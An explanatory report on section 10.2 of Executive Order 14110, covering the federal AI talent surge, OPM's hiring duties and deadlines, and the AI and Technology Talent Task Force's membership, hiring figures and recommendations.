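# Section 10.2 of Executive Order 14110 and the mandate of the US AI and Technology Talent Task Force

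## What was Executive Order 14110, and why did it deal with government hiring?

President Joe Biden used section 10.2 of *Executive Order 14110*, titled "Increasing AI Talent in Government", to direct US federal agencies to recruit, keep and train people with skills in artificial intelligence (AI). The section also created an AI and Technology Talent Task Force, a group of senior officials responsible for speeding up the hiring and tracking it. Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

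Hiring was a small part of Executive Order 14110. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, later checked some of the work, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts the total at more than 100 requirements, many due between 30 and 540 days after signing. They fall under eight priorities: the safety and security of AI, innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the federal government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Section 10 covers the government's own use. Its first half, 10.1, called for government-wide guidance, a chief AI officer in each agency, and minimum safeguards wherever an agency's AI affects people's rights or safety. Section 10.2 covers the staff who would have to carry this out.

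### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but presidents have issued them since George Washington asked the heads of departments for an account of their affairs. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer for members of Congress, explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated.

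An executive order cannot provide new money, because only Congress can appropriate it. Section 13 reflects this by making the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations". An agency told to hire AI specialists therefore had to pay them from its existing budget or persuade Congress to enlarge it. Section 13 also states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a job applicant could not sue under the order if a personnel office missed a deadline. The deadlines rested on the president's authority over the officials responsible for meeting them.

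The order's definition of "agency" left out independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Communications Commission. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, note that the order encouraged those regulators to take up certain tasks but set no deadlines for them.

An executive order lasts only as long as later presidents choose to keep it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes one policy that was reversed each time the presidency changed parties. George W. Bush revoked a Clinton order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's replacement in January 2009. A statute is much harder to undo because that takes another act of Congress. This matters for section 10.2 because several of the hiring powers it told agencies to use came from laws and regulations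 older than the order.

### Why hiring looked like the bottleneck

The order assigned work to over 50 federal entities, by Harris and Jaikaran's count, and some of that work was highly technical. The Department of Energy had 270 days to produce a plan for tools that could test whether an AI model's outputs might pose nuclear or biological threats. The Department of Health and Human Services had a year to set up a safety program to record clinical errors caused by AI in hospitals. Agencies were also using AI themselves. By December 2023, GAO had found about 1,200 current and planned uses in their inventories, though some entries were incomplete or wrong.

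Few doubted that this would strain existing staff. *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that Congress had failed to legislate and that the job had fallen to "understaffed" agencies. Government Executive (2024), a trade publication for federal managers, reported that experts thought agencies' AI plans would depend on hiring specialists and training existing employees. The Biden administration made the same point in the order's opening principles, which say that efforts to regulate and govern AI "start with people".

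Those people included more than engineers. The principles list procurement, ethics, law and management alongside technology, and section 10.2 uses the phrase "AI and AI-enabling talent". AI talent means people who build or test AI systems, while AI-enabling talent means the lawyers, product managers, recruiters and others an AI project needs to proceed.

Two years earlier, in 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, warned of an "alarming talent deficit" in the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. In *Technical Talent in Government*, part of its final report, the commission called this deficit the greatest obstacle to the country being ready for AI by 2025. The government paid less than private firms, its hiring process was cumbersome, and slow security clearances held back every attempt at reform. The commission compared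 430,000 open computer science jobs in the United States in 2020 with 71,000 new computer science graduates. The comparison is rough, since people already working in the field fill many openings, but it suggests that agencies were competing for workers in a tight labor market.

The Commission saw a bigger obstacle than pay, and the biggest overall, in the belief that technologists in government could not do meaningful work with modern tools, which was too often correct. If the Commission is right, quicker hiring and better pay would solve only part of the problem, because recruits would arrive and then leave. The support for this ranking is fairly thin, however. The Commission cites its staff's conversations in May 2019 with two Pentagon technology groups. Its finding also concerned defense and intelligence, whereas section 10.2 was aimed at the whole government.

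Agencies could buy the expertise from contractors instead of hiring, but the Commission argued that an agency with no technical staff of its own eventually loses the ability to judge what it is buying. The Commission also doubted that recruitment alone could close the gap, and wanted a new federal university to train digital staff for the civil service.

### How the federal government hires

Most white-collar federal jobs are paid under the General Schedule, which has fifteen grades, GS-1 to GS-15, with ten steps in each. A job's duties determine its grade. A manager hiring a machine-learning engineer cannot simply match a competing offer, although agencies can sometimes add recruitment bonuses, special salary rates or help with student loans.

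Each post also belongs to a job series, a numbered occupation. Information technology specialists are series 2210, computer scientists 1550, computer engineers 0854, data scientists 1560, and management and program analysts 0343. Qualification standards and special hiring permissions often apply to particular series and grades. AI had no series of its own in 2023, which made the AI workforce hard to count, because a personnel record that lists only "computer engineer" does not show whether the person works on AI.

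To fill a post in the *competitive service*, an agency advertises it publicly, rates and ranks the applicants, and gives veterans the preference that the law grants them. Under the traditional "rule of three", the manager then chooses among the three highest-ranked applicants. The *excepted service* consists of posts that agencies may fill outside this process. Schedule A is one list of such appointments, and section 10.2 refers to two parts of it, one for temporary posts that meet a particular need and the other for fellowships and similar programs.

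*Direct-hire authority* lets a federal agency fill competitive-service jobs through a shorter process. The agency must still advertise the job, but it may then appoint any qualified applicant without rating, ranking or veterans' preference, according to *Direct Hire Authority* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency. The authority cannot cover excepted-service posts or the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career managers. OPM can grant it to one agency or to all, but only on one of two grounds.

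- A *severe shortage of candidates*. An agency that applies on this ground has to document the shortage for every series, grade and location it wants covered, for example with figures on vacancies, applications and declined offers.
- A *critical hiring need*. Here the agency has to point to an event that makes the hiring urgent, and explain why the ordinary routes will not do.

OPM's examples of such an event include a new law, an environmental disaster and a presidential directive. The last example partly explains how the order could change hiring even though it could not fund any posts. The order could help establish the critical need that lets OPM waive the usual competition for jobs.

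### The bodies involved

Section 10.2 divided the work among White House offices, two central agencies, three programs that bring technologists into government, and several councils of agency officials. Their status in late 2023 was as follows.

| Body | Where it sat | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | White House | Advised the president on science and technology |
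| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | White House | Oversaw agencies' budgets and management |
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | Separate agency | Set hiring rules and granted direct-hire authority |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Separate agency | Supplied other agencies with buildings, purchasing and technology; its technology arm was the Technology Transformation Services |
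| US Digital Service (USDS) | Within OMB | Put technologists on teams that rebuilt important public-facing services |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Within GSA | Placed senior technologists in agencies to advise and to build prototypes |
| US Digital Corps | Within GSA | Hired early-career data scientists, engineers, designers and cybersecurity analysts |
| Chief Human Capital Officers Council | Across agencies | Brought together the agencies' heads of personnel |
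| Chief Data Officer Council | Across agencies | Brought together the officials in charge of agencies' data |
| Chief AI Officer Council | Across agencies, with OMB in the chair | Coordinated agencies' use of AI; section 10.1 called for it, and it first met in December 2023 |

### Steps before October 2023

Executive Order 14110 followed two orders on AI that Trump signed in his first term. According to GAO, the February 2019 order promoted research and development, and the December 2020 order set common principles for agencies' own use of AI. Congress then addressed the workforce in the AI in Government Act of 2020, which became law on December 27 of that year and appears in the notes to Title 40 of the U.S. Code.

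Section 105 of the Act gave OPM 18 months, until late June 2022, to identify the skills that AI jobs require and to create a job series for AI or improve an existing one. By the same deadline, OPM had to estimate, as far as appropriate, how many AI employees each agency had, and use that estimate to forecast how many each would need in two years and in five. If OPM had finished on time, the people drafting section 10.2 would have had at least a rough measure of the shortage they were trying to fix.

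OPM published the list of skills on July 6, 2023, a year after the deadline. The list has 43 general competencies and 14 technical ones, according to OPM's *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*, a later document under the same Act. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024) reported that other duties were still outstanding the following winter.

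The National Security Commission had recommended a civilian job series for AI, partly so that technologists could spend a career in their own field. OPM disagreed with this approach, replying that a single series was "not conducive to individual agency needs and missions". It said that AI work draws on mathematics, statistics, computer science and knowledge of a particular subject, and that people in many occupations do it. OPM proposed a guide to help agencies recognize AI work in any series, and maintained that this would satisfy the Act. OPM's position makes practical sense, since an agency may well want an economist or a civil engineer who understands AI but stays in their own occupation. But it seems a strained reading of the statute, because the Act calls for a new or improved series and a guide is neither. The guide also left the counting problem unsolved.

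The last step before the order came in September 2023, when OPM sped up hiring by giving agencies direct-hire authority for data scientists and operations researchers (who use mathematical models to improve decisions). OPM now lists both occupations, at grades GS-11 to GS-15, under a broader 2018 authority for science and engineering jobs. A companion authority, also from 2018, covers computer scientists, computer engineers and IT specialists, but only for cybersecurity work. So on the day Biden signed the order, an agency could use government-wide direct hire to recruit a computer scientist to defend its networks, but not to build or test its AI.

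## What did section 10.2 require, of whom and by when?

Section 10.2 has eight subsections, lettered (a) to (h). White House offices had to set priorities for a government-wide recruitment drive, which the order calls an AI talent surge. OPM had to review and explain the hiring rules, and agencies had to use those rules and train their own staff. The Secretary of Defense had to write a separate report. The order sets each deadline as a number of days from October 30, 2023, and the table converts these into dates.

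| Duty | Responsible body | Days allowed | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Identify priority mission areas, priority types of talent and faster hiring routes | OSTP and OMB | 45 | December 14, 2023 |
| (b) Convene the task force | Deputy chief of staff for policy | 45 | December 14, 2023 |
| (b)(i) Report to the president on AI capacity | Task force | 180 | April 27, 2024 |
| (b)(ii)–(iv) Carry out the task force's other three actions | Task force | No deadline | – |
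| (c) Plan rapid recruitment and begin it | USDS, Presidential Innovation Fellows, US Digital Corps, OPM, agencies' own talent programs | 45 | December 14, 2023 |
| (d)(i) Review hiring flexibilities, including direct hire | OPM | 60 | December 29, 2023 |
| (d)(ii) Consider excepted-service appointments | OPM | 60 | December 29, 2023 |
| (d)(iii) Coordinate a pooled hiring action | OPM | 90 | January 28, 2024 |
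| (d)(iv) Issue guidance on pay | OPM | 120 | February 27, 2024 |
| (d)(v) Establish policy on skills-based hiring | OPM | 180 | April 27, 2024 |
| (d)(vi) Establish a working group on technical hiring | OPM | 180 | April 27, 2024 |
| (d)(vii) Review the qualifications for senior executives | OPM | 180 | April 27, 2024 |
| (d)(vii) Put new qualifications into use, as appropriate | OPM | 365 | October 29, 2024 |
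| (d)(viii) Review the AI skills that civil engineers need | OPM | 180 | April 27, 2024 |
| (d)(ix) Assess ways to speed up personnel vetting | OPM | No deadline | – |
| (e) Use hiring and pay powers; plan and budget for AI staff | All agencies | No deadline | – |
| (f) Write job descriptions and a hiring guide for data scientists | Chief Data Officer Council | No deadline | – |
| (g) Train staff in AI | Head of each agency | No deadline | – |
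| (h) Report on gaps in AI talent for defense | Secretary of Defense | 180 | April 27, 2024 |

Seven of the fourteen dated duties were due within 120 days. Harris and Jaikaran list most of the same dates, but their table omits the vetting duty, all of subsection (e) and the October 2024 step for senior executives.

### Priorities and recruitment plans

Subsection (a) gave the directors of OSTP and OMB 45 days to identify where the government most needed AI staff, which kinds of people to recruit and develop first, and how to hire them faster. They had to consult the president's advisers on national security, economic policy and domestic policy, along with the director of the White House Gender Policy Council. The people they prioritized had to help carry out the order and use "enforcement and regulatory authorities to address AI risks". That wording could make a civil-rights lawyer who can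 investigate a biased algorithm as high a priority as an engineer.

The order gave OSTP and OMB, not the task force, the job of choosing these priorities. GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) also lists those two offices as responsible. The choice could be mistaken for the task force's because both offices' directors helped convene it and its own *AI Talent Surge Progress Report* (2024) lists the surge's priorities, beginning with the use of AI in government.

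Under subsection (b), the president's deputy chief of staff for policy had to convene the task force by the same date, to speed up and track AI hiring across the government.

Subsection (c) relied on existing government recruiters. USDS, the Presidential Innovation Fellows, the US Digital Corps, OPM and agencies' own technology talent programs had 45 days to develop plans for rapid recruitment and begin carrying them out, with the task force's support. They were to place people in "high-priority areas" and advance agencies' data and technology strategies. GSA's head, Robin Carnahan, expected some of the jobs posted on AI.gov to come through GSA's two fellowships, according to Government Executive's *Biden administration plans a multi-agency effort to surge AI recruitment*.

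### OPM's nine duties

Subsection (d), the longest part of section 10.2, assigns nine duties to the director of OPM, in consultation with the director of OMB. The stated purpose of these duties is to meet "the critical hiring need for qualified personnel". This wording matches one of the two legal grounds for direct-hire authority, so the order in effect provided part of OPM's justification for granting it.

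By December 29, 2023, OPM had to review the evidence on whether agencies needed more flexible hiring and working arrangements (duty i). The review had to cover government-wide direct-hire authority for AI and related technical roles, which OPM had to grant wherever the director found it appropriate. The order listed four occupations to examine at every General Schedule grade: IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers, and program analysts who focus on AI. Data scientists are not on the list, presumably because OPM had given agencies direct-hire authority for them a month earlier. The review also had to include any later job series derived from the four, which would have covered an AI series if OPM had split one off.

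OPM had the same 60 days to consider letting agencies make excepted-service appointments to carry out the order (duty ii). The order cites a paragraph of Schedule A that, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Excepted Service* (2023) rules, covers temporary and part-time jobs for which OPM decides the normal examining process is impracticable. Agencies could already use a neighboring paragraph to meet a critical hiring need, but only for 30 days plus an extension of up to 30 more, and few engineers would leave a job for so short an appointment. An ordinary temporary appointment under Schedule A can last a year, and the agency can usually extend it for another.

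Three of the duties concerned how agencies find and assess applicants. By January 28, 2024, OPM had to coordinate a pooled hiring action (duty iii), in which several agencies recruit from a shared group of applicants instead of each running its own search. Subject experts had to inform the process and the assessments had to test skills, which helps because a personnel specialist can check that a résumé mentions machine learning but may struggle to judge whether the applicant is good at it. By April 27, OPM also had to set guidance and policy for skills-based hiring across the government, so that people without the usual academic background could get AI, data and technology jobs (duty v). The same deadline applied to a working group of human-resources staff and technical experts that would help agencies with this kind of hiring (duty vi).

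OPM had until February 27 to issue guidance on using existing pay flexibilities and incentives for AI, AI-enabling and other key technical jobs (duty iv). The guidance could help managers who did not know that a recruitment bonus was available, but it could not change the pay laws, so it did not help agencies already offering the legal maximum.

OPM also had to consider what people outside AI jobs should know about AI. Candidates for the Senior Executive Service must meet standards called the Executive Core Qualifications. OPM had to review these by April 27 with data and AI literacy in mind, and put new ones into use, as appropriate, by October 29 (duty vii). OPM's *Executive Core Qualifications* explains that the standards test executive experience and potential, not technical expertise, which may be why the order refers only to "literacy". Because of the growing use of AI in critical infrastructure,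 OPM also had to review civil engineers and, where relevant, related occupations, and recommend how to ensure that they had enough AI expertise (duty viii).

The last duty was to work with the Security, Suitability, and Credentialing Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees federal background checks, on ways to streamline vetting for AI and related fields (duty ix). It is the only one of the nine with no deadline, which is surprising given the National Security Commission's complaint about slow security clearances. OPM could not change the vetting system alone, which may explain the missing date, but faster hiring would not help an applicant still waiting for a clearance.

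### What agencies had to do themselves

Subsection (e) required every agency the order covered to use all appropriate hiring authorities, including direct hire and Schedule A(r), to recruit AI and AI-enabling talent rapidly. Schedule A(r) covers fellowships and similar programs. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, these programs draw on limited pools of applicants and can include exchanges with private industry. No appointment may last more than four years, so Schedule A(r) is better suited to bringing in outside experts temporarily than to building a permanent staff.

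Agencies also had to take part in OPM's pooled hiring and, where appropriate, organize their own under the Competitive Service Act of 2015, which lets one agency share its list of eligible candidates with another. *Implementing Policy Guidance for the Competitive Service Act (Shared Certificates)*, by OPM's acting director, McGettigan (2018), requires the borrowing agency to make its appointment within 240 days of the list's issue. The job must also match the original in occupational series, grade, promotion potential and location.

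The rest of subsection (e) required agencies to use the kinds of pay incentives they already offered to cybersecurity and IT staff, and to advertise jobs under plain-language titles. Agencies also had to include AI talent, and related needs such as privacy and technology governance, in their workforce plans and budget requests, which is the closest section 10.2 comes to addressing funding.

Subsection (f) required the Chief Data Officer Council to create a library of position descriptions for data scientists and a guide to hiring them. A manager hiring an agency's first data scientist could use the library instead of writing a job description from scratch.

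Subsection (g) told the head of each agency to start AI training programs or make existing ones more available and more widely used. The training was for employees, managers and leaders in technology, policy, procurement, regulation, ethics and law. It was meant to teach them enough about AI to spot useful applications and reduce the risks. Agencies that paid for professional development were to make sure staff outside technical roles could get funding for AI courses too. The order set no curriculum, number of hours or share of staff to reach, so a short online course could satisfy it.

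### The defense report and noncitizens

Subsection (h) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to send the president a report on gaps in AI talent for national defense. The report had to cover four topics, all concerning noncitizens: the difficulty of hiring them, their access to classified information, their enlistment in the armed forces, and ways for the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to retain those vital to national security.

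The recommendations on classified information concerned Limited Access Authorizations at Defense Department laboratories. A person who is not a US citizen cannot hold a security clearance but may receive one of these authorizations. DCSA, the Pentagon's background-check agency, describes their limits for contractors in *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. An authorization goes no higher than the Secret level, covers one program or project, and ends when that work does.

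The Secretary of Defense had to recommend how to use an exception to the military's enlistment rules to recruit AI experts, but the order did not require the department to act on the recommendations. Enlistment is normally open to US nationals, permanent residents and people from three Pacific island states. The exception, in the U.S. Code's *Armed Forces* title, covers anyone with a critical skill that is vital to the national interest, provided the recruit will use it in their main daily duties. Recruits must pass all background checks before they report for training. Each military department must notify Congress and wait 30 days before it enlists more than 1,000 people in a year this way. An earlier recruitment program, Military Accessions Vital to the National Interest, relied on the same exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Nationals in the U.S. Armed Forces* lists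 that program as suspended.

### How much the wording demanded

Some of section 10.2's requirements were stricter than others. OPM had to "issue" pay guidance and "establish" a working group, and anyone could check later whether the guidance and the group existed. It only had to "consider" excepted-service appointments, so it could decide against them and still comply. GAO treated this as one of seven requirements from section 10.2 with clear deliverables, which seems generous, because an auditor can confirm that OPM considered the appointments without learning whether agencies gained a new way to hire.

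Some of the softer language had a legal reason. OPM can grant direct-hire authority only after finding that one of the two grounds exists, and section 13 preserves the authority that the law gives to agencies and their heads. If Biden had ordered OPM to grant direct hire, the director would have had to make the finding before looking at the evidence. A review, followed by a grant where appropriate, was probably the most the drafters could safely order.

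That reason is weaker for subsection (e), because agencies already had the powers it covers. Even so, the word "appropriate" occurs three times in its first two sentences, and each agency could decide for itself what was appropriate, so an agency that preferred its usual hiring process could keep using it with little risk of violating the subsection.

Section 10.2 contains no hiring target, budget or penalty. The order defines 33 terms, but not the section's central ones, "AI talent" and "AI-enabling talent", so two agencies could count the same lawyer differently. A target would have been hard to justify in October 2023, when the government had no reliable count of its existing AI staff. But without a baseline or a target, almost any increase in hiring could be described as a surge.

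Any pressure to meet the deadlines had to come from the White House. The deputy chief of staff for policy was to convene the task force and also chaired the White House AI Council, which was responsible for coordinating timely work on the whole order. Section 10.2 required only two reports to the president, one from the task force and one from the Defense Secretary. OPM had no separate duty to explain a missed deadline.

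### Deadlines that did not fit together

The priorities, the task force and the recruitment plans were all due on December 14, 2023. But the recruiters needed the priorities to know where to place people, and they were supposed to have the task force's help in making their plans. As written, the order allowed OSTP and OMB to announce the priorities on the same day that the plans for meeting them were due.

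Other dates also clashed. OSTP and OMB had to identify faster hiring routes by December 14, but OPM had until December 29 to decide on wider direct-hire authority and the excepted-service appointments. The task force had to include a representative of the agencies' AI council, which OMB did not have to convene until December 29. OPM's pooled hiring action had to use skills-based assessments three months before the government-wide policy on skills-based hiring was due. The task force's progress report was due on the same day as four of OPM's duties, too early to judge their results.

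These dates were deadlines, so officials could finish early or work on several pieces at once. The recruiting programs only had to "begin to implement" their plans by December 14, so they could revise them later. A stricter sequence would also have slowed a recruiting drive that was meant to be fast. But no one had an explicit duty to check the plans against the priorities, so whether they matched depended on how closely OSTP, OMB and the recruiters worked together in the first six weeks.

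## How was the task force convened, and what did it deliver?

The task force first met on November 17, 2023, 18 days after Biden signed the order and almost four weeks before the deadline for convening it. Officials told GAO that it met weekly at first and monthly from February 2024. The priorities, the recruitment plans and OPM's first hiring decisions were due during the months of weekly meetings, so the officials responsible could use those meetings to coordinate their overlapping deadlines.

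As convener, the deputy chief of staff for policy had to coordinate with the directors of OSTP and OMB and consult the National Cyber Director. GAO gives only the convener's title, but the deputy chief of staff was Bruce Reed. The order also made the deputy chief of staff the chair of the White House AI Council, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) names Reed as convening it. Biden seems to have cared about the order's talent provisions. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, recalled that they were among the things Biden asked about most, according to Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024).

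### The mandate in subsection (b)

To speed up and track AI hiring, the task force had to take four actions:

1. Track progress in increasing the government's AI capacity, and send the president a report with recommendations within 180 days.
2. Identify and circulate best practices for attracting, hiring, training and keeping AI staff, including practices on diversity and accessibility, and for planning and budgeting for them.
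3. Coordinate the use of fellowships, agencies' technology talent programs and personnel teams to make hires and fill gaps, in consultation with the director of OPM.
4. Convene a forum where AI professionals from different agencies could share what worked, partly so that more of them would stay.

The task force had no power to make an agency hire anyone. Section 10.2 also did not explicitly require agencies to send the task force hiring data, which made hiring harder to track.

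### Who sat on it

The order's list of task force members differs from the one OMB gave GAO, and both differ from the list in the task force's 2024 progress report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*.

| Office or body | The order | OMB's account to GAO | The task force's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy chief of staff for policy | Convener | Convener | Convener |
| OSTP and OMB | Coordinated with the convener | Members | Conveners |
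| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Member | Not listed |
| OPM | Member | Not listed | Member |
| GSA's Technology Transformation Services | Member | Member | Member |
| Presidential Personnel Office | Member | Member | Member |
| Chief Human Capital Officers Council | Member | Member | Member |
| Chief Data Officer Council | Member | Member | Member |
| Chief AI Officer Council | Member | Not listed | Member |
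| Agencies' technology talent programs | Members | Not listed | Not listed |

OPM's absence from OMB's list is probably an error, since OPM (2024) described itself in a November news release as one of the agencies represented. The Chief AI Officer Council could not have sent anyone to the task force's first meeting because the council did not meet until December 12. The talent programs are missing from both later lists, but OMB and GSA could represent the ones they housed. No large department, such as Veterans Affairs or Energy, is listed separately on any of the lists, and the agencies with most of the jobs to fill took part through the councils.

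### Applications before and after the first meeting

The task force dated its report April 26, 2024, one day before the deadline. According to the report, the technology talent programs received on average 288 percent more AI applications in the month after Biden signed the order than in earlier periods. From January to March 2024, applications for AI and AI-enabling jobs were double those in similar periods of 2022 and 2023.

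Some of these figures are weaker than they look. USDS reported the largest rise, 2,325 percent, and drew 3,109 new applicants, of whom 507 had AI or AI-enabling expertise. If the percentage refers to those 507, only about 21 such people had applied in the earlier period. For agencies' own hiring, the report's table lists a rise of about 200 percent, which would mean applications had tripled, not doubled.

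Officials told GAO that the task force had helped to streamline hiring, and they linked this to the rise in applicants. This cannot explain the early rise, because the two GSA fellowships received over 2,500 applications in the two weeks after the signing, before the task force had met. Publicity for the order and the technology industry's layoffs in 2023 are likelier causes. Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts* (2024) gives the layoffs as the background to a series of government job fairs. The task force also took credit for launching ai.gov/apply, the site that directed applicants to federal AI jobs, but OMB officials told GAO that USDS and OSTP had the page running in October.

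### Hires and plans

The task force reported hires and planned hires by route into government.

| Route | Hired, October 30, 2023 to March 31, 2024 | Planned, April 1 to August 31, 2024 | Planned, September 1, 2024 to September 30, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | 1 | 7 | To be decided |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 21 | 13 | To be decided |
| US Digital Corps | 0 | 52 | To be decided |
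| Agencies' own hiring | 150+ | No figure | 500+ |
| Total | 172+ | 72+ | 500+ |

The USDS figures in the table do not match the report's text. According to the text, USDS had hired 23 technologists and expected 8 more AI and AI-enabling experts by May 1. The 23 may include technologists of every kind, and the 8 may be the sum of the table's one and seven, but the task force did not explain the difference. The numbers are small, but OMB helped convene the task force, so hires at its own digital service should have been among the easiest to count.

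The task force also announced that the talent programs were on track to bring in 94 people by the summer, including the 22 they had already hired and 72 more they planned to hire. Nextgov/FCW's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going* (2024) correctly reported 94 as the total since the previous fall. GAO, relying on OMB, described them as 94 "additional" professionals, which makes it easy to count the first 22 twice.

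The only evidence of how many of these people were AI specialists comes from the two GSA fellowships. According to Government Executive, the fellowships expected to hire 114 technologists in 2024, about 75 percent of whom would work on AI. The task force counted 35 AI fellows and 51 AI-enabling fellows, so fewer than a third of the 114 were AI specialists. It published no such breakdown for the 150 people whom agencies hired themselves. If the split between AI and AI-enabling jobs was the same for them, about 60 were in AI jobs.

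Agencies planned to hire over 500 more people through the end of fiscal year 2025 in September, and reported needing over 350 beyond that to meet their current needs. Even if agencies had made all the planned hires, they would have filled only about three-fifths of the need they reported.

The figure of 500 excludes the Defense Department, which planned to hire over 2,500 AI and AI-enabling staff by fiscal 2024 and over 9,000 by fiscal 2025. Those numbers are far larger than the civilian surge, but they are hard to interpret because GAO had found in December 2023 that the department had no timeline for finishing defining and identifying its AI workforce.

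### A small survey of staff

The task force also surveyed 161 employees at 36 agencies. Over half thought their organizations lacked the right positions to build, manage or buy AI. Over half had no access to generative AI tools at work or did not know of any. About half lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI, and about half reported no clear process for requesting them.

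The survey covered an average of four or five people per agency, and the task force did not explain how it chose them, so the results cannot support precise claims about a workforce of 2.2 million. But they fit the National Security Commission's warning that technologists in government often lacked modern tools. The task force acknowledged that new recruits would need data and computing power to be effective, and promised to work with the Chief AI Officer Council on the gaps.

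### Ten recommendations

Three of the recommendations depended mainly on Congress:

- Fund AI and technology staff. The president's budget request for fiscal 2025 already included $70 million for AI innovation and chief AI officers, $20 million for AI and technology staff at USDS, and $8 million for hiring on digital service teams at eleven agencies. The task force also wanted Congress to lift a spending cap on a GSA fund so that the two fellowships could grow.
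- Pay for more recruiters, including $5 million for a technical recruiting team at OPM. This recommendation also urged managers to treat hiring as a core part of their teams' work.
- Give agencies more freedom over hiring and pay. OPM had already sent Congress a proposal to raise the limits on special salary rates and student loan repayments, among other changes.

The pay proposal mattered because the task force conceded that the government "cannot match private sector compensation" for technical jobs, and OPM's guidance had not changed the legal limits on pay.

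A fourth recommendation was to "institutionalize" the US Digital Corps and similar programs. The task force did not say who should do this, though a statute would have given the programs the most secure basis.

Two recommendations were for President Biden. The first was to direct OPM to run a pilot that rebuilt job classifications, qualifications and assessments around skills. The second was to encourage universities, nonprofits and state and local governments to lend more experts to federal agencies, as part of a wider appeal for the technology world to support careers in public service.

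That appeal had the clearest follow-up. Deirdre Mulligan, the principal deputy US chief technology officer, took up the theme in June, as the title *Growing the Commitment to Public Service in the Technology Ecosystem* (Mulligan, 2024) indicates. In July the White House announced commitments from inside and outside government that included nearly $100 million in funding. The money was for public-interest technology more broadly and for bringing technologists into government, so it did not replace the budgets agencies needed for salaries.

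The last four recommendations were for agencies or the task force. OPM was to improve USAJOBS, the federal jobs site, and explore new guidance on the hiring process with OMB. The National Science Foundation was to create scholarships for students who would then work on AI in government, if it had the funds. The task force was to explore exchanges of AI staff with other countries. It set no deadline for any of its ten recommendations.

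### From 150 hires to 250

After April, the published tracking was mostly a running total of hires. The White House announced over 200 on July 26, 2024, and over 250 on the order's first anniversary in October. OPM repeated the latter figure in November.

The totals rise by 50 people every few months, but they do not all cover the same groups. The April total of 150 excluded the talent programs, while the July total included the Presidential Innovation Fellows. The comparable April figure is 172, so the gain by late July may have been closer to 30.

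That would be slow compared with the plans. The talent programs alone intended to hire 72 people between April and August, which would have brought the total to 244 even if agencies hired no one themselves. By October, the Department of Homeland Security had also added more than 30 people to its AI Corps, a new team of specialists. Either the talent programs fell short, or agencies' own hiring slowed sharply, or the White House rounded its total down by a lot. The totals are minimums with no breakdown, so it is impossible to tell which.

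The description of the hires also changed. In April they were described as people in "AI and AI-enabling roles", but in October the White House called them "AI practitioners". It did not indicate that it had removed the lawyers, product managers and recruiters from the count.

Agencies supplied the numbers themselves, and for most of the first five months they had no common definition to follow. OMB's director provided one on March 28, 2024, three days before the end of the period that the April report covers, in the memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). The task force took from it a definition of AI and AI-enabling roles that could cover a great many jobs: positions whose contributions are "important for successful and responsible AI outcomes".

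Young also asked each agency to name an AI Talent Lead, who would track AI hiring and send data to OPM and OMB for at least as long as the task force existed. This was a sensible way to get better numbers, but the memo came five months after the order and only "strongly encouraged" agencies to take its steps on talent.

The biggest weakness is that the task force compared applications, but not hires, with those of earlier years. Agencies were already recruiting data scientists and computer scientists before October 2023, so the 250 hires include some people they would have hired without the order. Nobody published an estimate of how many.

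Outside observers were more generous. Denise Zheng, the chief AI officer at Accenture Federal Services, told Government Executive that over 200 hires was impressive given the competition for AI talent. Her company helps agencies with AI projects, so she knew the market but also had clients to consider. Pat Tamburrino, a former personnel chief at the Defense Department, thought the number of hires mattered less than the easier hiring process that the task force and OPM had set up. That seems the better argument for the task force, because a faster process could keep producing hires after the first group.

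### The other three actions

There is some evidence that the task force circulated best practices. It promoted a library of job descriptions from the Chief Data Officer Council and supported a four-month pilot course for federal recruiters, which USDS, OPM and OMB planned to begin in the summer of 2024. OPM also set up the Tech to Gov working group, in which personnel staff, recruiters and technical managers shared hiring practices. The order had assigned that group to OPM separately, so it is hard to say how much of the work was the task force's own. In March 2024, Young's memo told agencies to follow a planned hiring playbook, but the playbook was still only a plan when OPM reviewed AI staffing at 24 agencies. That review describes events from the last quarter of 2024.

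In January 2024, the White House credited the task force with leading a large joint effort to hire data scientists. GAO credits OPM with coordinating a shared data-scientist recruitment that month, a job the order assigned to OPM. Both accounts could be true, since OPM was a member of the task force.

The task force also supported virtual job fairs sponsored by a coalition led by the nonprofit Tech Talent Project. At the fall 2023 fair, 32 federal agencies advertised about 100 jobs. The task force counted over a hundred hires as a result but did not say how many were in AI. The fair on April 18, 2024 concentrated on AI. The task force counted over 800 technologists there, while OPM later counted more than 1,700 registrations, so perhaps half of those who signed up did not attend. The October 2024 fair had over 2,000 registrations and a waiting list of about 3,400.

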